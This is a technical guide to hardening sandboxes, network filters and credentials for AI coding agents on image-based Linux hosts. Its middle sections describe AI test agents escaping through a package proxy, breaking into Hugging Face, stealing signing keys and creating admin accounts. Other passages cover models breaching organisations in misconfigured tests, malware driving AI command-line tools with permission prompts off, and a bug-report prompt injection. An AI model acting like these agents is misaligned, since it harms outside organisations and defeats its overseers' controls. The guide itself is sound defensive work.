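An administrator choosing a sandbox has to weigh how much of the host's kernel the agent can reach against speed, memory use and compatibility. Google's gVisor is an intermediate choice between containers and microVMs. It handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes a much smaller set of requests to the host's kernel.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Copy Fail | The 2025 runc flaws | Januscape | Main costs |
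|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel, and a runtime that usually runs as root | Reaches the host's kernel | Full escape possible | No route without access to KVM | Almost none in speed or memory |
| Rootless container | The whole kernel, with a runtime that has few rights | Reaches the host's kernel | Mostly blocked | No route without access to KVM | Some limits on networking and storage; needs user namespaces |
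| gVisor | A small set of system calls | Probably blocked, because gVisor does not pass on the encryption interface | Uses its own runtime | No route without access to KVM | Slower system calls and file access; some programs do not work |
| MicroVM | The processor, KVM and the virtual machine monitor | Stays in the guest | An escape ends in the guest if the runtime runs there | Possible if the guest has nested virtualisation | Memory for each guest; a second kernel to patch; needs hardware support |

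The overheads in the table follow from how each method works, but their size depends heavily on the agent's tasks. A large software build opens and reads thousands of small files, the kind of work gVisor slows down most. A microVM usually runs at close to normal speed once started, but a dozen of them need memory for a dozen guest kernels. The administrator should time the lab's own builds before choosing.

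Sharing host files weakens any of these sandboxes. A microVM's guest cannot alter the host's cached files by exploiting a flaw in its own kernel, but if the host gives it a writable project directory, it can change the files in that directory with ordinary writes.

The microVM's need for hardware support also creates a problem in the cloud. The example machine is a physical computer, so its administrator can run a microVM with nested virtualisation turned off. If the host were a rented virtual machine, the microVM would need nested virtualisation because it would run inside another virtual machine. The cloud provider would have to offer the feature that exposed hosts to Januscape, and turning it off would stop the agent's sandbox from working.

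For the example machine, a microVM is the strongest choice if the lab expects hostile code and has enough memory. A rootless container with a stricter seccomp filter is a reasonable second choice. An ordinary container started by root is a poor choice for an agent because it shares as much of the kernel as a rootless one and makes runtime flaws far more dangerous.

### Patching with images

The administrator has to install a new kernel to fix a flaw in the old one, because neither a read-only image nor a better sandbox repairs it. An immutable system makes some parts of that job easier.

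An administrator tests the image with the repaired kernel on one machine, and the others then download the same image. On a conventional server, the package manager may list a repaired kernel as installed even though the machine has not restarted and still runs the old one, which an administrator can easily miss if she looks only at the package list. She can make the same mistake on an immutable system when a machine has downloaded an image but not yet started it, so she has to check the digest of the running image.

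An image update is also easy to reverse, which matters because urgent fixes often cause new problems. Ubuntu's first update for the runc flaws broke something that had worked before, and *USN-7851-2* (2025) announced a correction on 24 November, almost three weeks after the flaws were disclosed. On an immutable host, the administrator could have returned to the previous image within minutes. That image would have contained the vulnerable runtime, so she would have had to stop the agent from building containers until a corrected image was ready.

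The disadvantages are having to wait for a published image and then restart. To fix a runtime on a conventional server, the administrator updates one package, and new containers use the repaired version immediately. On the example machine she normally has to rebuild the image and restart, although bootc's temporary layer could hold the repaired runtime in the meantime. A kernel update usually requires a restart on either kind of system, but a live patch can repair the kernel's code in memory while the machine runs. SUSE offered live patches for Copy Fail, but Red Hat's live-patching technology could not repair Dirty Pipe.

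Until an image is available, an administrator can often turn off the vulnerable feature. Few programs need the kernel's encryption interface, and CERT recommended blocking containers' access to it. Docker began to do so by default on 4 May 2026, according to REinject, but had to revise the change two days later because of a regression. On the example machine, the administrator can block the interface in the container's seccomp filter without changing the system image.

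A signed boot chain can make such temporary measures harder to apply. Cozystack first told Talos administrators to turn off nested virtualisation with a setting on the kernel command line. Its later notice, *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux*, explains that machines with a signed boot image ignored the setting, because the signature covers the command line. The signature keeps attackers from changing the kernel's settings, and it blocked the administrators' change as well. Cozystack says the setting was "silently ignored", so administrators could have believed they were safe. Anyone who relies on a temporary measure should check that it has taken effect in the running kernel.

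### Days from disclosure to a patched image

The time to a patched release varied much more between flaws and between vendors than between immutable and conventional systems. The table includes both kinds of system, with times measured from the day of public disclosure.

| Flaw | System | Patched release | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc flaws, 5 November 2025 | Talos 1.11.4 (immutable) | 6 November | 1 |
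| Copy Fail, 29 April 2026 | Talos 1.12.7 (immutable) | 24 April | 5 days before |
| Copy Fail | Talos 1.13.0 (immutable) | 27 April | 2 days before |
| Copy Fail | Bottlerocket (immutable) | By 13 May | At most 14 |
| Copy Fail | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 (conventional packages) | 4 May | 5 |
| Copy Fail | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 (conventional packages) | 6 May | 7 |
| Januscape, 6 July 2026 | Talos 1.13.6 (immutable) | Apparently the same week | About 6 or fewer |
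| Januscape | Ubuntu (conventional packages) | None by 11 July | More than 5 |

The date for the runc fix comes from release notes copied in *Update ghcr.io/siderolabs/talosctl Docker tag to v1.11.4* (2025), and REinject gives Red Hat's dates. For Bottlerocket, AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) shows only that the fixed images existed by 13 May. Bottlerocket's release notes list the fix in an undated version, so the true figure may be much lower than 14. For Januscape, Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) refers to Talos 1.13.6 as already available when it discusses the third flaw "this week".

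Talos shipped the fix for Copy Fail early and the fix for Januscape later, mainly because of when the kernel's developers published them. They merged the Copy Fail fix on 1 April, 28 days before the disclosure, and Talos picked it up in a routine kernel update. The stable kernels with the Januscape fix appeared only two days before that flaw's disclosure, which left no time for a routine release. Installing regular kernel updates, and not only urgent security fixes, can therefore protect a machine from flaws that nobody has announced yet.

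Sarai gave vendors early notice of the runc flaws on 16 October, so Sidero Labs and others had almost three weeks to prepare. The administrator of the example machine does not get such notice. Her images depend on Fedora's packages, so she has to wait for Fedora's update and then build and test her own image.

The published dates also don't include the restart into the new image. A machine remains vulnerable until then, and an agent in the middle of a long task gives people a reason to postpone it. The state directory survives the restart, so the agent usually loses only the command it was running. When a reliable attack is already public, as with Copy Fail, the administrator should stop the agent as soon as she hears of the flaw and start it again on the repaired kernel.

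## Network access

An agent with network access can do serious harm from inside its sandbox, even on a fully patched host. It can upload the lab's source code, attack another company's server or publish a malicious package, though some of these also require a credential. A read-only system image does not prevent any of this, because sending data does not alter the image.

### Four kinds of destination

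The internet is the most obvious destination. Code in the sandbox can send stolen files there, download more tools or attack other organisations.

The host also runs network services, such as a database or a monitoring page. Developers often let these accept any connection from the same machine without a password because they assume every local program is trustworthy. The container's separate view of the network prevents the agent from reaching these services, unless an administrator gives the container access to the host's network.

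The example machine shares an internal network with eleven sister machines and the image server. Administrators tend to protect internal systems less carefully than public ones because a firewall keeps strangers out, but the agent is already behind that firewall.

A rented cloud machine adds a fourth destination, the metadata service, which the cloud provider runs at a fixed address that only the machine can contact. Programs use it to look up the machine's name and settings. If the administrator has given the machine a role in the cloud account, programs can also get temporary credentials for that role. The service can generally identify the machine a request came from but not the program that sent it, so a request from the sandbox may work as well as one from a root service. The agent then has some of the machine's rights at level 1, without escaping the sandbox. The example machine is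 a physical computer and has no such service. On a rented host, the administrator should block the sandbox's access to that address and give the role as few rights as possible.

### Calculating reach

The usual protection is an allowlist, a list of the network destinations a sandbox may contact, with all others blocked. An allowlist covers only direct connections, so an agent may also reach anything that an allowed destination will fetch on request or could contact if compromised.

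Suppose the example machine's allowlist consists of the model provider's API, the Git hosting service and the package proxy. The proxy runs on its own server in the lab and can connect to the other eleven machines, the image server and the internet. It fetches from any address the agent requests. If the administrator then restricts the proxy to two package registries, the effect depends on where she applies the restriction.

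| | Before | Restricted in the proxy's own settings | Also restricted by a separate firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed destinations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| What the proxy fetches on request | Anything it can connect to | 2 registries | 2 registries |
| What an attacker in control of the proxy can contact | 11 machines, the image server and the internet | 11 machines, the image server and the internet | 2 registries |
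| Reach | 3 + 11 + 1 = 15 known systems, and the internet | 3 + 2 = 5 while the proxy is sound; otherwise as before | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The allowlist is the same in all three columns. The proxy's own settings protect against an agent that requests something it should not have, but an attacker who has taken over the proxy can ignore them.

The figure of five also assumes that the two outside services fetch nothing for the agent. Many Git hosting services run automated jobs when code changes, and those jobs can usually connect to the internet. If the agent's Git token can start one, the agent can reach the whole internet through it. Some model providers also offer a web search that runs on their own servers and loads pages for the agent. The administrator can turn off the search and issue a token that cannot start jobs.

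### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out through a package proxy and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to work persistently and never meant to release. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

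The agents' containers had no direct internet access. They installed software through JFrog's package proxy, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The example machine has the same arrangement. OpenAI's proxy could connect to the internet, and many agents shared it.

Agents in training had already used the proxy to get onto the internet on 26 May. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, after the proxy had failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

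OpenAI built a new proxy, blocked the flaws it knew about and had it running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had found another flaw, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, and were on the internet again. Rebuilding a server, like booting a fresh system image, removes an attacker's changes but not undiscovered flaws in the software.

The table lists the main stages and asks of each whether an immutable host would have changed the outcome.

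| Date in July | What the agents did | Would an immutable host have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Got onto the internet through flaws in the package proxy | No. The flaws were in a running service that was allowed to connect out |
| 9 | Became root on the virtual machine around the sandbox | No. Root did not open the network; the proxy did |
| 9 | Took over a test application that a customer ran at the cloud company Modal, and used it as an outside base | No. They needed only its processor and its connection |
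| 10 | Found 14 users' Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset | No. The tokens were already public |
| 11 | Uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing programs reveal secrets and then run code, on 41 workers | No. An image would have contained the same flawed programs |
| 11–12 | Became root on at least one node and gained administrator-level access to a cluster | Hardly. Read-only files would have protected the node's programs, but the agents relied on credentials the cluster accepted |
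| 12–13 | Joined Hugging Face's private network and copied private data and four code repositories | No. The credentials were genuine |
| 19 | Used a kernel flaw to become root on one of OpenAI's own nodes, then took over the cluster | Not the attack, though a standard image makes replacing the nodes easier |

The events of 19 July set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in at Hugging Face, but they played no part in the break-in itself.

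The agents in this incident reached all four kinds of destination. They accessed the internet and two companies' internal networks, made the proxy query one of its own internal services, and collected temporary credentials from the metadata service on Hugging Face's cloud machines. In one case those credentials let an agent read information about a single worker and its node, but Hugging Face's cluster rejected its broader requests. The credentials' narrow permissions limited the damage there more than any feature of the operating system could have.

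The agents had little need to leave programs behind to keep their access. On 13 July they stole the key the proxy used to sign its administrators' tokens. Six days later, agents using a different model found a copy of that key in the proxy's storage and issued themselves new administrator credentials. Reinstalling every machine would not have locked them out unless somebody also replaced the key.

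Fetching container images by digest, a common practice on image-based systems, could have stopped part of the attack. From 9 July an agent tried to plant its own image in the proxy's storage under a trusted image's name, and succeeded. A machine that fetched the trusted image by name would have run the agent's image instead, but one that specified the digest would have rejected it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the planted image.

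### How large the attack was

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 recovered actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which dates them from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 actions an hour over just under 108 hours.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from OpenAI. It warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

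Accounts of the duration conflict, partly because they count from different events. OpenAI dates the first renewed internet access to 8 July, a day before Hugging Face's first recovered action. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) gives five days from "Thursday 8th", but that Thursday was the 9th. The two companies also seem to disagree about when the agents first ran a command as root on the outside base. Dubach, a blogger, takes 04:01 UTC on 9 July from Hugging Face's account, while OpenAI's timeline has 11:34. The companies reconstructed events from different logs, which may explain the difference.

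The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI estimates that they went from running code on one worker to controlling hosts in several clusters in under 13 hours. Weekly or even daily image updates would be too slow to interrupt an attack that fast.

The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access could have done far more damage.

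### The response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with a system that uses language models to sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, almost six days after the last action in Hugging Face's records. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

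OpenAI stopped the evaluation, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, reinstalled the compromised nodes and began rebuilding the whole cluster. It later removed the package proxy from that research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all work with the research model. JFrog fixed the proxy software in version 7.161.15, and Willison notes that the release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities.

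Reinstalling the nodes is where an immutable system would have helped most. Both companies also had to replace credentials, which no image contains.

OpenAI's new rules forbid high-risk workloads from accessing the internet directly or through another system ("transitive" access). This limits what a workload can ultimately reach, as well as which systems are on its allowlist. The company also requires these workloads to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from opening new connections. The proxy had been able to undo the sandbox's restrictions because no independent control restricted the proxy.

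### Tests that left the network open

Some agents have reached outside systems without exploiting a flaw in a proxy. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published a malicious package, which ran on 15 systems.

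An administrator can catch this kind of mistake by trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, and again after every update. The second check matters on immutable hosts because a wrong network setting in the image spreads to every machine at once, though the correction does too.

### Filtering by address, by name and by request

The simplest filter checks each destination's IP address against a list of allowed addresses. Large services use many addresses and change them often, and unrelated websites may share one. In practice, the list soon becomes outdated, or the administrator makes it so broad that it also allows connections to unrelated sites.

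Filtering by domain name avoids this. The filter checks the name that a program looks up or requests when it opens an encrypted connection, but it cannot distinguish between customers of the same service. If the Git hosting service is on the allowlist, the agent can upload the lab's code to a stranger's repository there as easily as to the lab's. OpenAI's agents passed commands and stolen data through public datasets at Hugging Face, a site that many AI developers would have to allow. Lookups can also carry data, so the sandbox should be able to look up only names on the allowlist.

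A filter that inspects requests can be more selective. It decrypts the traffic and reads each request, so it can, for example, allow downloads from every repository but uploads to only one. The container has to trust a certificate that the filter issues, and some programs don't work with this setup. The filter also has access to every password and token that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. It cannot reliably detect a secret that the agent has disguised inside an ordinary upload.

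None of these filters controls what an allowed server does next. In October 2026 the security company AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could be made to contact an attacker's server while checking a digital certificate, and so pass data on. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker, and AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine".

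The approved server fetched something on request. Address and name filters would both have allowed the connection. A filter that ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own would probably have kept the certificate from the server, but it would then have to check certificates safely itself.

AIR sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it did demonstrate the flaw. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. As of 13 October 2026, there was no patch, and according to Hoffman, Vercel did not yet know how to write one. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Until a fix exists, users of the service can shorten their allowlists and keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

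### Where the filter runs

A filter is useful only while the agent cannot switch it off, and that depends on where it runs.

| Place | Lowest level of access that can switch it off | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's container | 1 | Stops mistakes, but not an attacker |
| The host's firewall | 3 | Shares a kernel with the agent |
| A separate firewall on the lab's network | None of the four | Cannot easily tell the agent's traffic from the host's |

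On the example machine, the agent has its own user account, and the host's Linux firewall can filter connections by the account that opens them. The firewall rules therefore still apply if the agent escapes from the container into that account (level 2). At level 3, the agent has root and can remove them. An immutable system does little to prevent this, because the active rules are in the kernel's memory and root can override the image's defaults in /etc.

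A separate firewall continues to work even if an attacker controls the host's kernel. The July incident provides some evidence for this. An agent that had become root on the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet only by going through the proxy, which those controls allowed.

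The separate firewall's allowlist covers the whole machine, so it needs five entries instead of three. The two extra entries are the image server, which the host needs for updates, and the computer that receives its logs. The administrator should therefore use both firewalls, with the shorter list on the host. If she runs the agent in a microVM with its own network address, the separate firewall can apply the shorter list to the agent too.

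### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the filter on the same computer as the agent but outside the host kernel's control. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host.

The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine and the filter in another, called the Airlock VM. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. All its connections and file accesses go to the Airlock VM, which checks them against the user's policy, adds credentials to approved requests and keeps a log. If the agent takes over its own guest kernel, it still doesn't control the policy or the log. The design also allows for a hostile host, so the policy should hold even against an attacker at level 4, although that attacker could stop both machines.

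This shifts trust to the hardware, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM, which has to process whatever the agent sends it. The researchers do not claim to have closed every hidden channel, such as signals in the timing of the agent's activity.

The paper reports that file performance and the delay of short messages each worsened by less than 15%. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70% compared with a direct connection inside one virtual machine, so a large transfer would take about 2 to 3.3 times as long. The paper predicts little effect on typical agent tasks. This is plausible, since an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and a lab's internet connection is often slower than the link between two virtual machines. The measurements come from a development board that only approximates the intended Arm hardware, so results on that hardware could differ.

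The lab could not adopt Airlock soon because the prototype needs Arm's confidential computing technology, and versions for AMD and Intel processors are left to future work.

Airlock's guarantees also do not cover misuse of services that the policy allows. If OpenAI had run its agents in Airlock with the package proxy on the allowlist, the agents could still have exploited the proxy, but they could not have altered the log of their connections to it.

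## Credentials the agent can read or use

An open connection is often useless without a credential, such as the example machine's Git token. Anyone who copies that token can change the lab's code from another computer, where the lab's firewalls do not apply.

Copying a secret only requires reading it, and the protections on the system image do not restrict reading. A program that passes every hash check can still display a token. The agent also needs the token for its normal work, so the permissions have to allow the agent to read it.

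### Where secrets sit

| Place | Typical contents | What code with the agent's rights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | API keys, database passwords | Copy them |
| Files in the home directory | SSH keys, cloud and package registry credentials | Copy them, unless the sandbox hides the files |
| Key agents | SSH and signing keys | Use them, but normally not copy them |
| Browser sessions | Cookies that keep a person logged in | Copy them if it can read the browser's files |
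| Container secrets | The model API key, the Git token | Copy those the container receives |
| Tokens mounted by an orchestrator such as Kubernetes | Permission to send commands to the cluster | Copy the current token, and its replacement later |

Environment variables are settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts, so when an agent installs a package, the package's installation script usually receives the agent's variables. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who found database credentials in the environment variables of a Kubernetes pod. The attackers used these credentials to reset passwords on valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

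Container secrets keep a key out of the container image, which matters if the image is public. Podman hands the secret to the container when it starts, as a file or an environment variable. In Red Hat's prototype, OpenClaw's configuration refers to the keys by name, so they do not appear there as plain text. But the agent process still has to obtain the key to use it, and other code running under the same account in the container can usually do the same. Podman also stores secrets unencrypted by default, in the home directory of the account that created them. In the prototype that is the agent's own account, so code at level 2 can read them there. (Access to a container runtime's control socket can expose the secrets of every container it manages.)

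A developer's laptop holds far more than the example machine, including her SSH keys, the source code of other projects and her browser sessions. Copying a session cookie often gives access to a website without a password or a second factor. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore argues that a sandbox on such a laptop should deny access to the rest of the home directory by default. Running the agent under its own account, as the example machine does, has much the same effect.

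### Copying a secret and using one

An attacker who controls an agent can copy any secret the agent can read, then use it from anywhere until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the agent can only use a secret, another program holds it and carries out the operation, so the attacker normally has to keep control of the agent to continue using it.

An SSH key agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps private keys in memory and uses them to sign login requests. Code that can contact it can log in to any server that accepts one of the keys, but can't retrieve the keys from it. This is safer than a key file, though an attacker who logs in once may be able to add their own key to the server and return without the original. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee starts a separate key agent for the sandbox and loads a signing key into it, so the sandbox doesn't use the developer's usual key agent.

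Red Hat, which is working to integrate NVIDIA's sandbox software OpenShell into its AI platform, studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found three arrangements:

- The whole agent runs in the sandbox without credentials, and a proxy outside controls its connections.
- A platform runs the agent's reasoning elsewhere and sends only commands to a disposable sandbox. The platform adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox.
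- Only the code that the agent writes runs in the sandbox. The agent process stays outside, with full access to the credentials.

Red Hat considers the last of these a reasonable start but advises companies to move production agents to one of the others. The example machine confines the whole agent but also puts the credentials inside the sandbox, which gives up much of the benefit.

### The Nx compromise

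On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software projects with about six million installations a week. According to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attacker stole the team's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in an automated job on GitHub, and the malicious versions stayed available for about four hours.

When somebody installed the package, a script searched the computer for credentials and posted them in a new repository under the victim's GitHub account, according to the Nx team's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025). The script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, the registry that distributes Nx. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, also lists SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. An extension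 for the editor VS Code downloaded the latest version to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to trigger the theft. The advisory names AI agents among the other programs that may install a package without anyone noticing.

The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. When it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to contain secrets. StepSecurity (2025) called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools.

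This part of the attack worked poorly. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) examined 366 systems on which the script had targeted such a tool, and only 95 produced the list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives several reasons. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and almost a quarter of those to Gemini failed because the tool could read only its working directory by default. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the attackers obtained with the tools' help. The script's ordinary code took most of the secrets, from places its author already knew.

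Two days later, somebody used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts in this second wave, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. In a third wave, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories of a single organisation. The two companies' figures for the first two waves differ:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
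|---|---|---|
| First wave: extent of the leak | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| First wave: distinct secrets | More than 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with a local AI tool | About 50% | 33% |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

The companies collected their data separately, and Wiz counted users while GitGuardian counted repositories. The gap in the last row is harder to explain, because GitGuardian's figure is both higher and earlier. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the repositories from the second wave, of which 11,168 were still valid.

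### Would an immutable system have helped?

The script changed few files on the victims' computers. It added a line to .bashrc and .zshrc, two shell startup files, so that opening a terminal would try to shut down the computer. It also left a list of file paths, and sometimes a backup of that list, in the temporary directory /tmp. Installing the package had already put files in the project folder and the package manager's cache. All these places are writable on an immutable system, and the theft did not depend on the changes to the startup files.

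GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS. Since version 11, released in 2020, macOS has started from a read-only system volume that Apple signs. GitGuardian doesn't give the versions, but few developers would still have been using a version older than 11 in 2025. So most victims probably lost their tokens even though their operating system's program files were verified and read-only.

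On the example machine, the script would have run inside the agent's container, without access to other accounts' files. Any change it made to the container's startup files would have disappeared when the administrator recreated the container. But the script could have read the Git token, and the allowlist would not have stopped an upload to GitHub if the lab hosted its code there. The package proxy could have prevented the attack if the administrator had set it to hold back new versions for a day, since npm removed the malicious versions within hours.

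Google Cloud describes a company that lost its production systems after attackers stole one developer's GitHub token. The attackers obtained the token after the developer opened an editor with the Nx extension, and they used it to reach a GitHub service account. The company's Amazon cloud trusted automated jobs from its GitHub account, so the attackers could also obtain temporary Amazon credentials. Those credentials belonged to a role that could create other roles, and the attackers created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the first theft. They then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's repositories public.

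The Amazon credentials were temporary, as security guides recommend, but they lasted long enough to be used to create an administrator role that did not expire with them. Stolen credentials were just as important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Calculating the exposure of a token

An administrator can compare tokens by multiplying the number of repositories each one gives access to by the number of hours it stays valid. Suppose the lab's organisation has 50 repositories.

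| Token | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole organisation, 90 days | 50 × 90 × 24 | 108,000 |
| One repository, 90 days | 1 × 90 × 24 | 2,160 |
| Whole organisation, one hour | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| One repository, one hour | 1 × 1 | 1 |

Google Cloud recommends limiting which repositories a token can access and how long it lasts, and GitHub's fine-grained tokens allow both. If the agent works on one project at a time, the administrator can restrict its token to that project immediately, but a token that expires every hour requires a service to issue replacements.

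The measure gives every hour equal weight, although attackers can do most of their damage in the first few minutes. In the second wave of the Nx attack, Wiz saw what appeared to be a single automated program publish more than 5,500 repositories in about ten hours. At that rate, 50 repositories would take less than six minutes. A one-hour limit does little against an attacker who is ready to act, but it makes a token useless to someone who finds it later in a log, a backup or a public leak. If malicious code is still running beside the agent, it can copy each new token as it arrives.

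The measure also doesn't account for what the token permits or how much the repositories matter. A token that can only read one repository scores the same as one that can delete it. Nor does the measure account for indirect access. A repository may contain a password for something else (GitGuardian counted 2,399 such repositories in the second wave), or it may start jobs that have rights in a cloud account.

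### How the credential broker works

Red Hat's prototype uses a small gateway called service-gator as its credential broker. devaipod's *Service-gator Integration*, the documentation of a tool that runs coding agents in containers, explains the gateway in more detail. A request to GitHub goes through these steps:

1. The administrator stores a GitHub token as a Podman secret and gives it to the gateway's container. The agent's container does not receive it.
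2. She writes a policy that lists repositories and what the agent may do with each. It can read, create draft pull requests, manage unfinished reviews, or have full write access.
3. The agent sends the gateway a request through MCP, a common protocol for connecting AI agents to tools.
4. The gateway compares the request with the policy. It refuses a forbidden request and uses the token to send a permitted one to GitHub.
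5. GitHub checks the token and carries out the request. The gateway returns the result to the agent without the token.

The same method works for the model API key. OpenShell's proxy, for example, adds the key to requests as they leave the sandbox. The agent still has the lab's source code, so Red Hat's claim that "even a compromised agent holds nothing to exfiltrate" is true only of credentials.

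How well the broker protects the token depends on where it runs.

| Place of the token | Lowest level that can copy it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own container | 1 |
| A broker's container under the agent's account | 2 |
| A broker under a separate account on the same host | 3 |
| A broker on another machine | None of the four |

The last row assumes that the broker has no exploitable flaw. The administrator should give the broker a token for only the repositories the agent needs, because a broker with the organisation's 108,000 repository-hour token would be a valuable target. She should also take the Git hosting service off the sandbox's allowlist, or malicious code could still upload the lab's source code there using the attacker's own token.

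In devaipod's design, the developer works in a separate container that holds the token. If she runs the agent's code there to test it, that code can read the token despite the broker.

### Harmful requests that the policy permits

A broker can check what the agent requests but not why the agent requests it. For example, a bug report might contain hidden instructions to search the organisation's repositories for passwords and put them in a draft pull request on a public project. If the agent follows them and the policy allows it to read every repository and create that draft, the broker will carry out each request, and anyone will be able to read the passwords.

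devaipod recommends read access to every GitHub repository the token can reach, and calls this the "safest default" for productive work. It does prevent the agent from changing or deleting code. But it also gives a misled agent all the organisation's private code, which it could then try to send out by another route. The example machine's agent works on a few known projects, so a list of those projects would be safer and cost little.

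Write access can do harm even when people review every change before merging it. The Nx attack began with a pull request whose title contained code, and an automated job ran that code without the team merging anything. If a project's jobs also run on drafts, anyone with permission to create a draft can start them.

Some products use narrower rules. NVIDIA's *How do I give an AI coding agent scoped access to GitHub* (2026) describes ready-made policies that restrict requests by address, type and the program making them. Its GitHub policy lets only Git and GitHub's command-line tool connect. This blocks unknown programs brought in by malware, but it doesn't stop a misled agent, which would use the two approved programs.

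Limiting what the agent reads can be more effective. GitHub's tools for agents can hide content below a chosen level of trust, and do so automatically for public repositories. Wang and Zheng propose dividing a task into stages with different rights, so that the stage that reads strangers' text has no network access. An attacker's instructions could still affect the text this stage passes on, so the next stage should accept only a narrow format, such as a list of file names.

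The administrator can require a person's approval for requests that are hard to undo, such as deleting a repository or publishing a package. After the attack, the Nx team began requiring manual confirmation with a second factor for every release, and it no longer stores an npm token that somebody could steal.

### Revoking credentials and rebuilding the host

GitHub and other services keep their own records of which tokens are valid. Reinstalling the example machine deletes its copy of the Git token but does not revoke the token, so the attacker's copy still works. Deleting the leaked data does not revoke it either. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens from the Nx attack were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the public repositories that contained them. On the evening of 29 August, almost 80% were still valid. The figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub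 revoked tokens.

Many victims did not know they needed to revoke credentials. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations that the attack had seriously affected, and most of them first learned of it from Wiz. The script had often uploaded the stolen data to employees' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover.

Published advice differs on the order of recovery. Wiz's first guide starts by removing the malicious package and replaces credentials last, while Strumpflohner's begins with the accounts. Revocation should come first, because stolen tokens stay usable during a rebuild, which can take hours. In the Nx attack, the second wave started about 42 hours after the first malicious version appeared, so anyone who had revoked the tokens within a day would have escaped it.

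New credentials should come last, since an attacker who still controls the machine would copy those too. For the example machine, this gives the following order:

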